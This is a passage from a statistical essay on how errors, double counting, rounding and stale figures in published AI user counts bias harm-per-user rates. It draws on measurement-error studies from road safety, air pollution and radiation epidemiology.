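Of the variance in the event count, 1,000 comes from Poisson variation and 40,000 from not knowing the exposure. The standard deviation is about 202 events, or 20 percent of the expected 1,000. The Poisson model alone gives a standard deviation of 32 events, or 3 percent.

Dividing the variance by the square of the expected count gives a general formula for the relative uncertainty of a rate:

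$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{E(Y)} + \sigma_R^2},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the coverage ratio, here 0.2. The first term shrinks as harmful events accumulate, and the second does not.

| Expected events | Uncertainty from chance alone | Uncertainty with a 20% spread in exposure | Share of 95% Poisson intervals that contain the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 37% | 90% |
| 100 | 10% | 22% | 62% |
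| 1,000 | 3% | 20% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 20% | 8% |

The last column, which uses a normal approximation, shows that the standard interval becomes less trustworthy as more harm reports are collected, because it narrows around an estimate that is still wrong by about 20 percent. The error in the usage figure is almost negligible with 10 events, but with 10,000 events it is Poisson variation that is almost negligible, so an analyst should put any remaining effort into improving the denominator.

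Reliability engineers deal with the same problem when records are poor. Smith, in *Bayesian Inference using Python*, gives the example of a valve that failed to open on one occasion, at a plant that did not record the number of attempts to open it, which was somewhere between 12 and 40. Smith's model gives each number in that range the same probability and averages over them, which amounts to assuming that the true number scatters around the middle of the range. Smith warns that ignoring such gaps can lead to false conclusions, although allowing for them makes estimates less precise. Ignoring the gap would matter little in this example, because a single failure already has a relative uncertainty of about 100 percent, and the unknown number of attempts raises that only to about 105 percent.

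An analyst with data on many products could notice the problem, because the counts would vary far more than a Poisson model allows. In the example above, the variance is 41 times the mean. A negative binomial model would widen the intervals to match, but it can't show whether products with the same reported usage differ in how dangerous they are or only in how many people actually use them. A single product over a single period gives only one count, so the analyst has to get the spread from another source.

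Peterson and colleagues tested how much a full model of the denominator helps by simulating deaths in Georgia's counties 50 times, with true populations scattered around survey estimates. They compared a model that allowed for this scatter with one that took the populations as exact. The two models estimated the coefficients for the counties' characteristics about equally accurately. Peterson and colleagues conclude that denominator error matters for each county's own risk, but their results support this only weakly. Allowing for the scatter reduced the typical error in a county's log relative risk from 0.052 to 0.050 with population estimates from WorldPop, a computer-generated map, but increased it from 0.019 to 0.025 with the survey's own estimates. Population figures are also much more accurate than most AI usage figures, so these results are weak evidence of how much the full model would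 help with errors of 20 percent or more.

### Ratios between two products

Many statements about AI safety are comparisons, such as "chatbot A causes twice as much harm per user as chatbot B". The ratio of two harm rates contains the error of both denominators. If the errors are independent and each is 20 percent, the relative uncertainty of the ratio is

$$\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.20^2} = 0.28.$$

With 1,000 events per product, Poisson variation adds almost nothing to the spread of the apparent ratio between two products' harm rates. If the products are equally dangerous, a 95 percent range for that ratio runs from about 0.57 to 1.75. An analyst who treated usage as known would expect a range from 0.92 to 1.09, and would find a significant difference in about three quarters of equally dangerous pairs.

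Berkson error also biases the average of these ratios slightly. If two products are equally dangerous and the errors are 20 percent, A's apparent rate divided by B's averages about 1.04, and so does B's divided by A's. This is again due to the asymmetry of division, because the error in the second product's rate is in the denominator. Using the logarithm of the ratio avoids this bias.

Classical error adds a larger bias when products differ in reported size. In the running example, products reported at 200 million have an apparent rate of 9 and those reported at 50 million have 12, so the larger products appear a quarter safer.

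A rate ratio may also compare the same product in different years. *Trends in epidemiology* (Amodio, Zarcone and colleagues, 2021) uses Italy's official population figures to show how a change in the denominator alone can alter such a ratio. The 2011 census found over a million fewer residents than the running estimates had suggested, and officials later added many people back. When Amodio and colleagues held the number of disease cases constant from year to year, the national disease rate appeared to rise by 2.1 percent in 2012 and to fall by 1.8 percent in 2014. In Lazio, the region around Rome, it appeared to rise by 4.2 percent and to fall by 5.3 percent.

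The national changes were statistically significant for a disease that affects 100 in 100,000 people, but not for one that affects 10 in 100,000. The false change was 2.1 percent in both cases, but 60,000 cases a year give a much narrower interval than 6,000. A company that changes how it counts users could create a similar trend in its harm rate, and the trend would look more certain for a bigger product.

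Amodio and colleagues also cite a study of local population estimates in which errors of 20 percent could make a rate ratio 1.5 times its true value. If one denominator is 20 percent too high and the other 20 percent too low, the ratio is wrong by a factor of $1.2/0.8 = 1.5$.

### Does harm grow in proportion to use?

The offset builds in the assumption that twice the use brings twice the harm. To test it, an analyst can estimate the coefficient instead of fixing it:

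$$\log E(Y) = a + b \log W.$$

If $b$ is one, harm is proportional to use. If $b$ is below one, each unit of use appears safer in larger products. Road safety researchers call this pattern "safety in numbers". *Can a safety-in-numbers effect and a hazard-in-numbers effect co-exist* (Elvik, 2013) reports a coefficient of 0.761 for pedestrians at 159 marked crossings in Oslo. With car traffic held constant, one percent more pedestrians was associated with about 0.76 percent more accidents related to the crossing.

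Estimating the coefficient reintroduces a slope, which classical error can flatten. In the running example, harm is exactly proportional to true use, yet the coefficient is about 0.8 for products of average size, ranging from about 0.67 near 50 million reported users to 0.89 near 200 million. Under Berkson error, the coefficient is one. So a coefficient of 0.8 could mean that large products are safer, perhaps because their makers can afford better safety teams, or that the usage figures are noisy.

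The strength of the false pattern depends on how much the products differ in size. Suppose the true sizes are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. If classical error puts 95 percent of the reported figures within a factor of two of the truth, the coefficient is 0.98, and a product reported at ten times another's size looks about 5 percent safer. If 95 percent are only within a factor of ten, the coefficient is 0.79 and the larger product looks 38 percent safer. Moderate errors therefore have fairly little effect on a comparison of a thousand apps of all sizes, but they can seriously distort a comparison of only the leading chatbots, which differ less in size.

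Another way to look for safety in numbers is to plot each product's harm rate against its usage, but $W$ then appears on both axes. If $W$ is too high for a product, its point moves to the right and down. *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs* calls such patterns tautological associations and traces the problem to the statistician Karl Pearson, who warned in 1897 that two ratios with a common denominator are correlated even if their numerators are unrelated. In Pearson's example, which *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* retells, a biologist divides the lengths of two leg bones by the length of an arm bone. The two ratios would be highly correlated even if someone had shuffled the bones between skeletons.

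Elvik used random numbers to demonstrate the problem. He independently drew the numbers of accidents, pedestrians and cars at 159 imaginary crossings. He then plotted accidents per pedestrian against pedestrians per car and got a strong safety-in-numbers pattern. He advises measuring exposure as a count, never as a rate or share. When he did this, plotting accidents per pedestrian against the number of pedestrians, the pattern was weaker but still visible.

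This second pattern seems partly real, although Elvik treats it as an artefact too. If the number of accidents doesn't depend on the number of pedestrians, each pedestrian is safer when there are more of them. For AI products, a similar pattern could come from the numerator. If newspapers ran about ten stories a year on harm from each chatbot regardless of its size, the apparent harm rate would be roughly inversely proportional to usage, even if the usage figures were perfect and the true rate were constant. Using a plain count, as Elvik advises, would not help here, nor would it remove the effect of classical error in the count.

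### When the reported figure is the median

So far the error has averaged zero. Analysts of AI usage often express their uncertainty differently and say that a figure is probably right to within a factor of two. For a report of 100 million, that puts the truth between 50 million and 200 million, with even odds of being above or below 100 million. The natural model for such a statement is

$$X = W e^{V},$$

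where $V$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. True exposure is then log-normal and the reported figure is its median. The error still looks like Berkson error, since the truth scatters around the report, but the average of a log-normal quantity is higher than its median:

$$E(X \mid W) = W e^{\sigma^2/2}.$$

The possible usage values above 100 million extend further from it than those below, so average usage is more than 100 million. Total harm is proportional to average usage, so the pooled rate is too high by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/2}$.

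If "within a factor of two" means a 95 percent range, then $\sigma = \log 2 / 1.96 = 0.354$ and the factor is 1.065. Products reported to have 100 million users average 106.5 million and cause 1,065 events a week, so the apparent rate is 10.65 per million instead of 10. The rate is 17 percent too high if the range is a factor of three each way, 40 percent too high for a factor of five, and about double the true rate for a factor of ten. Pooling more products does not reduce this bias, because it is the same in each of them.

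Classical error on the log scale has the opposite effect. If reported usage scatters around true usage, with the true value as the median, total reported usage is too high by the same factor and the pooled rate is too low. If the reports are accurate to within a factor of two, the pooled rate is 9.4 instead of 10. So two analysts could agree that a usage figure is accurate to within a factor of two but disagree about the direction of the bias.

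Peterson and colleagues use the same log-normal form for their county populations, where an error of 5 percent gives a bias of only about 0.1 percent. The larger biases above arise when usage figures could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Does Berkson error cause no bias?

Berkson error can bias a harm rate, although statisticians often distinguish it from classical error by saying that it causes no bias. That claim depends on several premises, each of which can fail for a harm rate.

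One premise, that true exposure averages the reported figure, is false in the log-normal case. The best evidence on how much this can matter comes from *Impact of exposure measurement error in air pollution epidemiology*, by Goldman, Mulholland and colleagues (2011). They treated six years of daily carbon monoxide readings in Atlanta as the true exposure and used data on 166,950 emergency visits for heart and circulatory disease. They then added errors of the size typical of 12 pollutants, and fitted a Poisson model to 1,000 simulated series for each pollutant and type of error.

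With no added error, each extra part per million of carbon monoxide was associated with 1.39 percent more visits. Classical error on the log scale lowered this effect by 18 to 92 percent, depending on the pollutant. Berkson error on the log scale raised it by 2 to 31 percent, in the worst case to 1.82 percent more visits. The increase occurred because, as derived above, true pollution exceeded the reported value by a constant factor on average, so the model overestimated the number of visits per reported unit. When Goldman and colleagues varied the type of error step by step, the bias vanished when the error was Berkson on the ordinary scale. Both kinds of error also made the results less statistically significant.

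The claim also depends on the shape of the relationship between exposure and harm. A rate with an offset assumes a straight line, but in most Poisson regressions exposure is an explanatory variable and expected harm is $e^{\alpha + \beta X}$. If $X = W + U$, and $U$ is normal with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ everywhere, averaging over the error gives

$$E(Y \mid W) = e^{\alpha + \beta W + \beta^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

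The coefficient $\beta$ is unchanged, as predicted by the theory that Muff and colleagues cite for their seedling experiment. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* also states that pure Berkson error does not bias the coefficient in a simple regression. But the constant has risen by $\beta^2\sigma^2/2$. Researchers who study pollution or seedlings can ignore this rise because they want $\beta$, but a harm-rate analyst wants the constant, which is $\log \lambda$. The offset is the special case in which the explanatory variable is the logarithm of exposure and $\beta$ is one, so the same equation that leaves the coefficient unchanged raises the constant by $\sigma^2/2$ and produces the 6.5 percent bias in the pooled rate.

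Berkson error is more of a problem in logistic regression, which models the probability that a given person comes to harm. An AI researcher might use it with records of individual users, giving each user the average hours for their age group. Muff and colleagues note that Berkson error leaves logistic estimates only approximately right, even with unlimited data. Oraby, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression*, using the job histories of 813 Canadians from a study of magnetic fields and brain cancer. Everyone in an occupation got the same exposure value.

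Oraby and colleagues asked whether that value should be the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean, which is lower and equals the median when exposure is log-normal. The arithmetic mean worked better in their simulations with gamma-distributed exposure, although an earlier study with log-normal exposure found that the geometric mean did. When they compared people within groups matched on traits such as age and sex, neither mean nor their own correction gave accurate estimates. These results may not carry over to AI harms, because most AI harms are rare, whereas the main simulation gave even an unexposed person a 73 percent chance of a tumour. Oraby and colleagues did not simulate Poisson regression because they expected essentially the same results.

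For a harm rate with an offset, expected harm is proportional to exposure, so the arithmetic mean is the right denominator whatever the distribution. If an analyst combines several guesses at a usage figure with a geometric mean, as forecasters often do, the result is close to a median and the harm rate is too high.

A model with several uncertain variables can be biased in either direction. *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health* simulated daily deaths with two pollutants at once, both with pure Berkson error. Most of the estimated effects were too large, by 1.5 to 8.2 percent, but the effect of nitrogen dioxide in the scenario for Europe was 7.9 percent too small. An analyst who models chatbot harms with uncertain figures for both users and hours per user could not assume the direction of the bias.

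## What a published user count measures

A usage figure has Berkson error only if the coverage ratio of actual to reported users, $R = X/W$, averages one among products with the same reported figure. When $R$ isn't one, dividing the reported harm rate by $R$ gives the rate per actual user. If a chatbot causes 12 harmful events per million reported users, but every 100 reported users are 80 different people, then $R$ is 0.8 and the rate is 15 events per million people.

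Outsiders usually can't calculate $R$ for a major chatbot because they see only $W$. But AI companies explain some of how they count users, and that is often enough to tell whether $R$ is likely to be above or below one.

### Accounts, browsers and people

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) explain their user counts in unusual detail in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Several of them work at OpenAI, and they had access to the company's records of its consumer plans. They describe their daily message totals as exact. User counts from the same records should also have almost no random error, unlike estimates from a survey or a web-traffic panel, but it is uncertain what they count.

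Chatterji and colleagues counted more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users at the end of July 2025. They identify users by email address if they log in and otherwise by browser cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a returning browser. Someone can therefore be counted twice if they have two accounts, use ChatGPT without logging in on both a phone and a laptop in the same week, or clear their cookies and come back. The researchers expect the count to "somewhat exceed" the number of people, but they don't estimate by how much.

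Errors in the other direction, such as a couple sharing one account, are presumably rarer, so if exposure means people, $R$ is a little less than one and the reported harm rate is a little too low.

The definition has also changed over time. For November 2022, five days after ChatGPT's launch, the paper reports more than one million registered users. It then reports logged-in weekly users, with more than 100 million after one year and almost 350 million after two. The July 2025 figure of 700 million also includes logged-out users. OpenAI had let people use ChatGPT without an account since April 2024, so the 350 million figure leaves out some people who were already using it.

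Chatterji and colleagues say only that logged-out users were a minority. If logged-out users made up a fifth of the July 2025 total, there were 560 million logged-in users, and the logged-in count had grown by 60 percent since November 2024, not the 100 percent found by comparing the two published figures. The change of definition alone would then lower the measured rate of harm per user by 20 percent.

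Google has said less about what it counts. Its August 2026 announcement, *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*, refers to people. Alphabet's October presentation to investors instead lists "1B+" monthly active users, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The number of people and the number of active users are the same only if Google can recognise one person across several accounts.

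### Plans and products outside the count

Leaving out part of the use pushes $R$ above one, the opposite of what double counting does. The 700 million figure covers ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans but not the Business, Enterprise and Education plans. Suppose a court sanctions a lawyer for citing cases that ChatGPT invented. The incident goes into the numerator whichever plan the law firm pays for, but the lawyer may not be in the denominator. An analyst could fix this by dropping incidents on the excluded plans, but reporters rarely mention which plan was involved.

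OpenAI's more recent *Signals individual data* (2026), which is updated regularly, has similar limits. It covers messages on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but excludes enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI warns that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use.

The use that a product's user count excludes can matter more over time, even if the definition of the product stays the same. Chatterji and colleagues found that technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12 percent of ChatGPT use in July 2024 to around 5 percent a year later. They suggest this may be because programming with AI had grown very fast outside ChatGPT, through coding agents and the API that lets other software call OpenAI's models. If an analyst divides all coding accidents involving OpenAI's models by the number of ChatGPT users, the rate will rise as programmers move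 to other tools, even if the models are as safe as before.

A news story about dangerous advice from "Google's AI" could concern any of three products, so it is hard to tell which user count to use as the denominator. Google's conference announcement, *I/O 2026* (2026), gives more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and more than 1 billion for AI Mode, a chatbot-like form of search. The Gemini app, which Google counts separately, had about 900 million.

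The user counts for AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app add up to 4.4 billion, but many people use more than one of these products. If everyone who uses AI Mode or the Gemini app also sees AI Overviews, there are only 2.5 billion different users. Overlap alone therefore makes the combined harm rate uncertain by a factor of almost 1.8.

### A week or a month

OpenAI announces weekly users and Google announces monthly users. Anyone who uses a product in a given week has also used it in that month, so a product's monthly count is at least as large as its weekly count. The difference is the number of people who used it that month but not that week.

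Suppose 60 million people use a chatbot every week, and another 160 million use it in one week out of four. The chatbot has 100 million weekly users but 220 million over four weeks. If it causes 4,000 harmful events in that time, the rate is 40 per million weekly users or about 18 per million monthly users. Two identical chatbots would seem to have harm rates that differ by a factor of 2.2 if one company published its weekly users and the other its monthly users.

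ChatGPT's ratio of monthly to weekly users isn't public. Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect*, an article about OpenAI's preference for weekly active users (WAU), suggests that nearly 1 billion weekly users could correspond to 2 billion or more monthly ones. This is a conjecture based on the view that ChatGPT probably retains few of its users from week to week, but nothing published rules it out. Any comparison of harm per ChatGPT user with harm per Gemini user therefore needs a large allowance for the counting window.

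Mobile Dev Memo also points out that a company can influence a weekly count through timing. A new model temporarily brings back lapsed users, so a count taken then will be unusually high. If the count is 10 percent above the quarter's average and an analyst uses it for the whole quarter, $R$ is 0.91 and the estimated harm rate is 9 percent too low.

A count taken on a fixed schedule can still fall in an unusual week. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) charts the growth of weekly users by region, counting users as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month. The January value therefore covers 25 to 31 December, when fewer people are at work or school. The charts also exclude users under 18, which matters most for harms to teenagers. The 2025 count of 700 million does not exclude them, so the two OpenAI publications define "weekly active users"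 differently.

### When the coverage ratio changes

A coverage ratio other than one is less of a problem if it is constant. If $R$ is 0.8 every year, the estimated harm rate is 20 percent too low every year, but its trend is correct. If $R$ changes, the estimated harm rate can change even when the true rate does not.

Suppose 10 percent of a chatbot's reported users are duplicates, so that $R$ is 0.9. The company then makes it easier to use the chatbot without an account, and the share of duplicates rises to 20 percent. The true rate stays at 15 harmful events per million people, but the reported rate falls by 11 percent, from 13.5 to 12 per million users, since $0.8/0.9 \approx 0.89$. A company could easily announce a fall of this size as the result of a safety update.

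The closest real example comes from road safety. In *Bayesian adjustment for measurement error in an offset variable*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues reanalysed a Michigan law on teenage drivers, and their result depended heavily on the denominator.

### Teenage drivers in Michigan

In 1997 Michigan introduced graduated licensing. New teenage drivers first had to drive under supervision, then alone with restrictions on night trips and passengers, before getting a full licence. Zhang and colleagues studied whether this lowered the rate of fatal crashes among teenage drivers. They used crash counts from the state's 83 counties for 1990 to 1996, before the law, and 1998 to 2004, after it.

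The right denominator is the number of licensed teenage drivers, but Michigan had this number only for the whole state. For each county it had only the number of teenagers, which an earlier analysis of the same data had used as the denominator. Here $W$ is the number of teenagers, $X$ is the number of licensed teenagers, and $R$ is the share of teenagers with a licence.

That share fell after the law came in, as the number of teenagers in Michigan rose and the number with a licence fell.

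Zhang and colleagues fitted two Poisson models. One used the number of teenagers as the offset and gave each county its own effect on the crash rate. The other added the coverage ratio:

$$\log E(Y_{ij}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_{ij} + \beta_2 B_i + \beta_3 T_j + \log W_{ij} + \log R_{ij}.$$

Here $i$ is the county, $j$ is the year, $A$ is the unemployment rate and $B$ measures how rural the county is. $T$ is 0 before the law and 1 after it, so $\beta_3$ is the effect of the law on the logarithm of the crash rate. Since nobody knew $R_{ij}$ for a single county, Zhang and colleagues modelled it as

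$$\mathrm{logit}(R_{ij}) = \mathrm{logit}(r_j) + \eta_i,$$

where $r_j$ is the known share of licensed teenagers in the whole state that year and $\eta_i$ is the county's departure from it. The logit, or logarithm of the odds, keeps every share between 0 and 1. This is a Berkson model because the unknown county values scatter around a known state value.

| | Number of teenagers as offset | Adjusted for licensed share |
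|---|---|---|
| Effect of the law, $\beta_3$ | −0.30 | −0.12 |
| 95% interval | −0.42 to −0.18 | −0.24 to 0.00 |
| Change in the crash rate | −26% | −11% |
| Effect of unemployment | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Effect of rurality | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Model fit (WAIC, lower is better) | 2648.2 | 2648.6 |

The percentages come from $e^{-0.30} = 0.74$ and $e^{-0.12} = 0.89$. With the adjustment, the estimated effect of the law shrinks by more than half, and its interval reaches zero. The effects of unemployment and rurality hardly change. When Zhang and colleagues fitted yearly trends instead of a single step, the adjustment similarly reduced the estimated decline after 1997 from about 4 percent a year to about 1 percent, with an interval that included zero.

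The gap between the two estimates is 0.18, and $e^{-0.18}$ is 0.84, so the share of teenagers with a licence must have fallen by about 16 percent between the two periods. This information comes from the state totals, $r_j$. The county scatter, $\eta_i$, probably contributes very little, because it is the same before and after the law. An analyst who just multiplied each county's teenagers by the state share for that year should have got nearly the same answer. Zhang and colleagues used a Berkson model, but the correction that mattered was to the average of $R$, which was well below one and falling.

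The county part of the model is also less reliable. Without county data on licences, the model has to infer $\eta_i$ from the crashes themselves, so it can't distinguish a county where teenagers drive more dangerously from one where more of them have licences. Zhang and colleagues tried to include a second set of county effects, but the computation did not work well. Their estimates are fine for judging the law but not for ranking counties.

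The two models fit the crash data almost equally well. The simpler one can compensate for omitting the change in $R$ by attributing a larger effect to the law, so the crash counts alone aren't enough to detect the omission. Zhang and colleagues had to rely on the state licence records to justify the adjustment. Similarly, an analyst of AI harms would need outside information about usage to detect a falling coverage ratio, because checking how well a model fits the harm counts would not reveal it.

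Zhang and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that the estimate of −0.30 has no valid interpretation as the effect of the law. Crashes per teenager fell by 26 percent because drivers per teenager fell by about 16 percent and crashes per driver fell by 11 percent ($0.84 \times 0.89 = 0.74$). A parent or a health department might care about the total, and a licensing law can work by keeping some teenagers off the road. But the 26 percent does not all reflect safer driving. Neither the total decline nor the decline per driver can clearly be attributed to the law, since the study had no comparison state, and cars or roads may have become safer in the same years.

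### Judging an update by harm per registered user

Suppose a chatbot company releases a safety update and reports harm per registered user. Many registered accounts belong to people who no longer use the chatbot, so accounts are a poor proxy for exposure, as teenagers were in the Michigan study. The numbers below are invented to give the same percentages as that study.

| | Before the update | After the update | Change |
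|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 200 million | 216 million | +8% |
| Weekly users | 100 million | 90 million | −10% |
| Harmful events per week | 1,000 | 801 | −20% |
| Events per million accounts | 5.0 | 3.7 | −26% |
| Events per million weekly users | 10.0 | 8.9 | −11% |

Few people close their accounts, so the number of accounts keeps growing even as 10 million people stop using the chatbot. The coverage ratio falls from 0.50 to 0.42. The company could truthfully announce that harm per registered user had fallen by 26 percent, although harm per person still using the chatbot had fallen by only 11 percent.

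This is worse than the Michigan case in one respect, because crashes per teenager is at least a rate for a group people care about, while a rate that counts dormant accounts is not. The 20 percent fall in events is the relevant figure for total harm, and the 11 percent is the relevant one for the chatbot's safety.

Weekly users would also be an imperfect denominator, because part of the 11 percent could come from the remaining users sending fewer messages each.

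### Rounded figures, floors and milestones

Published user counts are usually rounded, and the wording around them matters.

Rounding to the nearest value causes little trouble if the steps are small. If Alphabet rounded the Gemini app's users to the nearest 50 million, a report of 950 million would mean between 925 and 975 million, so the error would be less than 3 percent. Within such a narrow band, the truth is about as likely to lie above the middle as below it, which makes the error close to Berkson. (In the earlier example, rounding flattened the slope because the steps of 100 million were twice the standard deviation of product sizes.)

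A figure such as "more than 900 million" is a floor, so $R$ is at least one and the harm rate calculated from it is too high. If a company announces floors in steps of 100 million and true usage is equally likely to be anywhere in the step, true usage averages 950 million and the calculated rate is about 6 percent too high. Pooling many products doesn't remove this bias, because the floors are all too low. An analyst could add half a step to each floor, which would make the error close to Berkson again.

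The published figures for the Gemini app mix several of these types. They come from Rijo, Google's conference announcement and SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

| Announcement | Monthly users | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 650 million | Rounded |
| February 2026 | More than 750 million | Floor |
| First-quarter results, 2026 | Not stated | Missing |
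| I/O conference, 2026 | More than 900 million | Floor |
| July 2026 | 950 million | Rounded |
| 11 August 2026 | More than 1 billion | Floor |
| 28 October 2026 | More than 1 billion | Floor |

An analyst who needs a user count for the first quarter of 2026 might carry forward the 750 million from February. The midpoint between that and July's 950 million is 850 million, so the harm rate could be about 13 percent too high.

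Growth rates calculated from minimum user counts are unreliable too. Rijo calculates that the app grew by about 5 percent in the three months to October, from 950 million to 1 billion users. But it had already passed 1 billion by 11 August, eleven weeks before Alphabet repeated the figure. The 5 percent is therefore a minimum and may leave out most of the quarter's growth. If the app kept growing at its average pace since October 2025, it had about 1.1 billion users by the end of October 2026, and a harm rate based on the published figure of 1 billion would be nearly 10 percent too high.

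When a user count is published as "nearly" a round number, the round number overstates it, whereas with "more than" it understates it. Mobile Dev Memo cites a press report that ChatGPT had "nearly 900 million" weekly users in mid-December 2025. It calculates growth of 12 percent since October by using 899 million, the highest figure consistent with that wording. If the true number was 870 million, growth was about 9 percent, and a harm rate based on 900 million would be 3 percent too low.

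Milestone figures also go out of date. A company that announces its billionth user on the day it happens gives an almost exact count for that day. People then keep using that figure until the next milestone, which could be a year away, even as the true number changes. Companies have little reason to announce a decline, so if a chatbot peaks at 100 million users and then loses a third of them, analysts may keep dividing by 100 million, which understates the harm rate by a third.

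### Old figures

The error from an old figure can be much larger than the error from rounding. OpenAI announced 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, and at its developer conference in September 2026 it gave a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. Someone who divides the harms of September 2026 by the older figure has a coverage ratio of

$$R = \frac{1{,}200}{800} = 1.5,$$

and overstates the harm rate by half. This assumes that both figures count the same thing. The newer one may include people who use only OpenAI's other products. If there were 100 million of them, $R$ would be 1.375 and the overstatement 38 percent.

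If a product's user count grows 50 percent in a year, or about 3.4 percent a month, using a three-month-old count makes the harm rate about 11 percent too high, and using a six-month-old count makes it about 22 percent too high. Most successful AI products have been growing, so old counts will tend to make AI look more dangerous than it is. Double counting users makes the harm rate too low, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

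Even a recent user figure can be the wrong denominator for harms counted over a year. If ChatGPT's weekly users rose steadily from 800 million to 1.2 billion during that year, they averaged 1 billion. Dividing the year's harms by the opening figure makes the rate 25 percent too high, and using the latest figure makes it 17 percent too low. An analyst with both figures can avoid most of this error by dividing by their average. An analyst with only one should at least limit the count to harms from a short period around its date.

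## Errors that are shared or tied to the harm

Even if a usage figure covers the right date and the right group of users, and is as likely to be too high as too low, the usual case for Berkson error needs two more assumptions. The errors must be independent of one another, so that they average out over many products, countries or months, and unrelated to the harm. Both assumptions are doubtful for published AI usage figures.

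### One company figure, one unknown factor

Suppose a company reports 700 million weekly users worldwide, and an analyst wants a harm rate for each of 50 countries in each of 12 months. The analyst splits the total by each country's share of visits to the chatbot's website, which gives 600 usage figures. The errors in these shares vary by country and month. But if duplicate accounts inflate the company's total by 10 percent, they also inflate all 600 figures by 10 percent.

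An error of this second kind is a shared error. Radiation researchers have studied shared errors closely because their dose estimates often depend on a few numbers that nobody knows exactly. For example, they reconstructed thyroid doses for people who had lived near the Hanford nuclear site in the 1940s and 1950s. Every estimate depended on the total amount of radioactive iodine the site had released, so an error in that total affected every estimate. *Errors and Uncertainties in Radiation Dose Reconstruction for Epidemiology* (Strom, 2010) gives the general rule that combining measurements cancels uncorrelated errors but not correlated ones.

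A simple model separates the two parts:

$$X_i = S\,V_i\,W_i.$$

Here $S$ is one unknown factor for all the units, $V_i$ is a separate factor for each unit, and both average one. Kwon, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *Frequentist model averaging for analysis of dose–response in epidemiologic studies*, simulate radiation doses with this formula. If an analyst pools $n$ units of equal size, the relative uncertainty that the usage figures add to the harm rate is approximately

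$$\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{n}},$$

where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_V$ are the standard deviations of the two factors. More units shrink only the second term. With 20 percent for each:

| Usage figures pooled | Uncertainty if all errors were independent | Uncertainty with the shared factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 12 | 5.8% | 20.8% |
| 50 | 2.8% | 20.2% |
| 600 | 0.8% | 20.0% |

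An analyst who overlooked the shared factor would report an interval about 25 times too narrow and could not detect the mistake from the data. Independent errors make the countries' harm rates vary more than a Poisson model predicts, but a shared error changes every rate by the same percentage and adds no visible scatter.

The damage depends on how widely the units share an error. Stram, Preston and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses*, using dose estimates for 1,782 American veterans of nuclear weapons tests. They assumed errors of 50 percent, shared completely among men who had, for instance, served on the same ship during a test. The confidence intervals hardly changed unless the effect of radiation was very strong, because most pairs of veterans shared no error. A study of 100 chatbots from 100 companies that each count users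 in their own way would resemble the study of veterans. A study of one chatbot in 50 countries would be more like Hanford, as would a study of 100 chatbots whose usage estimates all come from one web-traffic panel that misses people who use mobile apps.

Stram and colleagues also show that shared error does not invalidate a test of whether radiation has any effect. If the true effect is zero, multiplying the doses by a wrong factor leaves it at zero. This result helps little with AI harm rates, where the dispute is usually about how large the rate is.

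### Can a single number have Berkson error?

The definitions of classical and Berkson error describe a pattern across many figures. ChatGPT had one true number of weekly users at the end of July 2025 and OpenAI's researchers reported one number, so there is only one gap between them, and a single gap can't be correlated with anything. Wu and colleagues treat classical and Berkson error as two types of unshared random error. They class an error in a parameter that affects a whole group as systematic, because the parameter's true value is unknown but fixed. On this view, the ChatGPT count is wrong by some unknown amount, and it makes no sense to ask whether that error is classical or Berkson.

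Stram and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the true doses as a draw from all the doses that are possible given what researchers know. The probabilities then describe the researchers' knowledge, and a single number has Berkson error if the possible true values average out to that number. A computer generates hundreds or thousands of possible sets of doses, drawing the shared quantities once per set for everybody and the individual quantities separately for each person. Each person's average dose across the sets replaces their unknown true dose. If the sets represent the possibilities correctly, the estimated slope in a linear model is unbiased, but its interval is too narrow unless the analyst allows for the shared errors.

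Kwon and colleagues argue that researchers must not treat the average as unbiased, because nobody can guarantee that the assumed probabilities for a shared quantity match reality. They call that assumption "untestable and very strong".

The objection seems right about any single study, but the state-of-knowledge reading is useful because it requires analysts to use what they know. The ChatGPT count of 700 million does not have Berkson error even in this sense, because Chatterji and colleagues expect it to exceed the number of people. Suppose an analyst believes that between 5 and 25 percent of those users are duplicates, with every value equally likely. The average is 15 percent, so the denominator should be 595 million, which does have Berkson error given the analyst's beliefs.

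But if the true share of duplicates is 25 percent, there are only 525 million people, and a rate based on 595 million is 12 percent too low in every country. An analyst who makes many such estimates for different companies may be right on average, and could check this if the true numbers were ever published. But readers of one study have only one of these estimates, so its error isn't averaged out.

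### Errors that persist from year to year

The best evidence on how shared errors affect an estimate comes from Hoffmann, Laurier and colleagues (2018), in *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies*. They used the records of 5,086 French uranium miners exposed to radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. They simulated lung-cancer deaths with a true coefficient of 2 per 100 working level months (the usual unit of radon exposure in mines), so each additional 100 units multiplied the death rate by $e^2$, or about 7.4. They then added errors to the yearly exposures and analysed the data as if there were none, repeating this 100 times for each type of error.

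| Error in the yearly exposures | Bias with Berkson error | Bias with classical error |
|---|---|---|
| Large, unshared | −38% | −59% |
| Small, unshared | −10% | −13% |
| Small, shared between workers | −9% | −13% |
| Small, shared within a worker | −28% | −34% |

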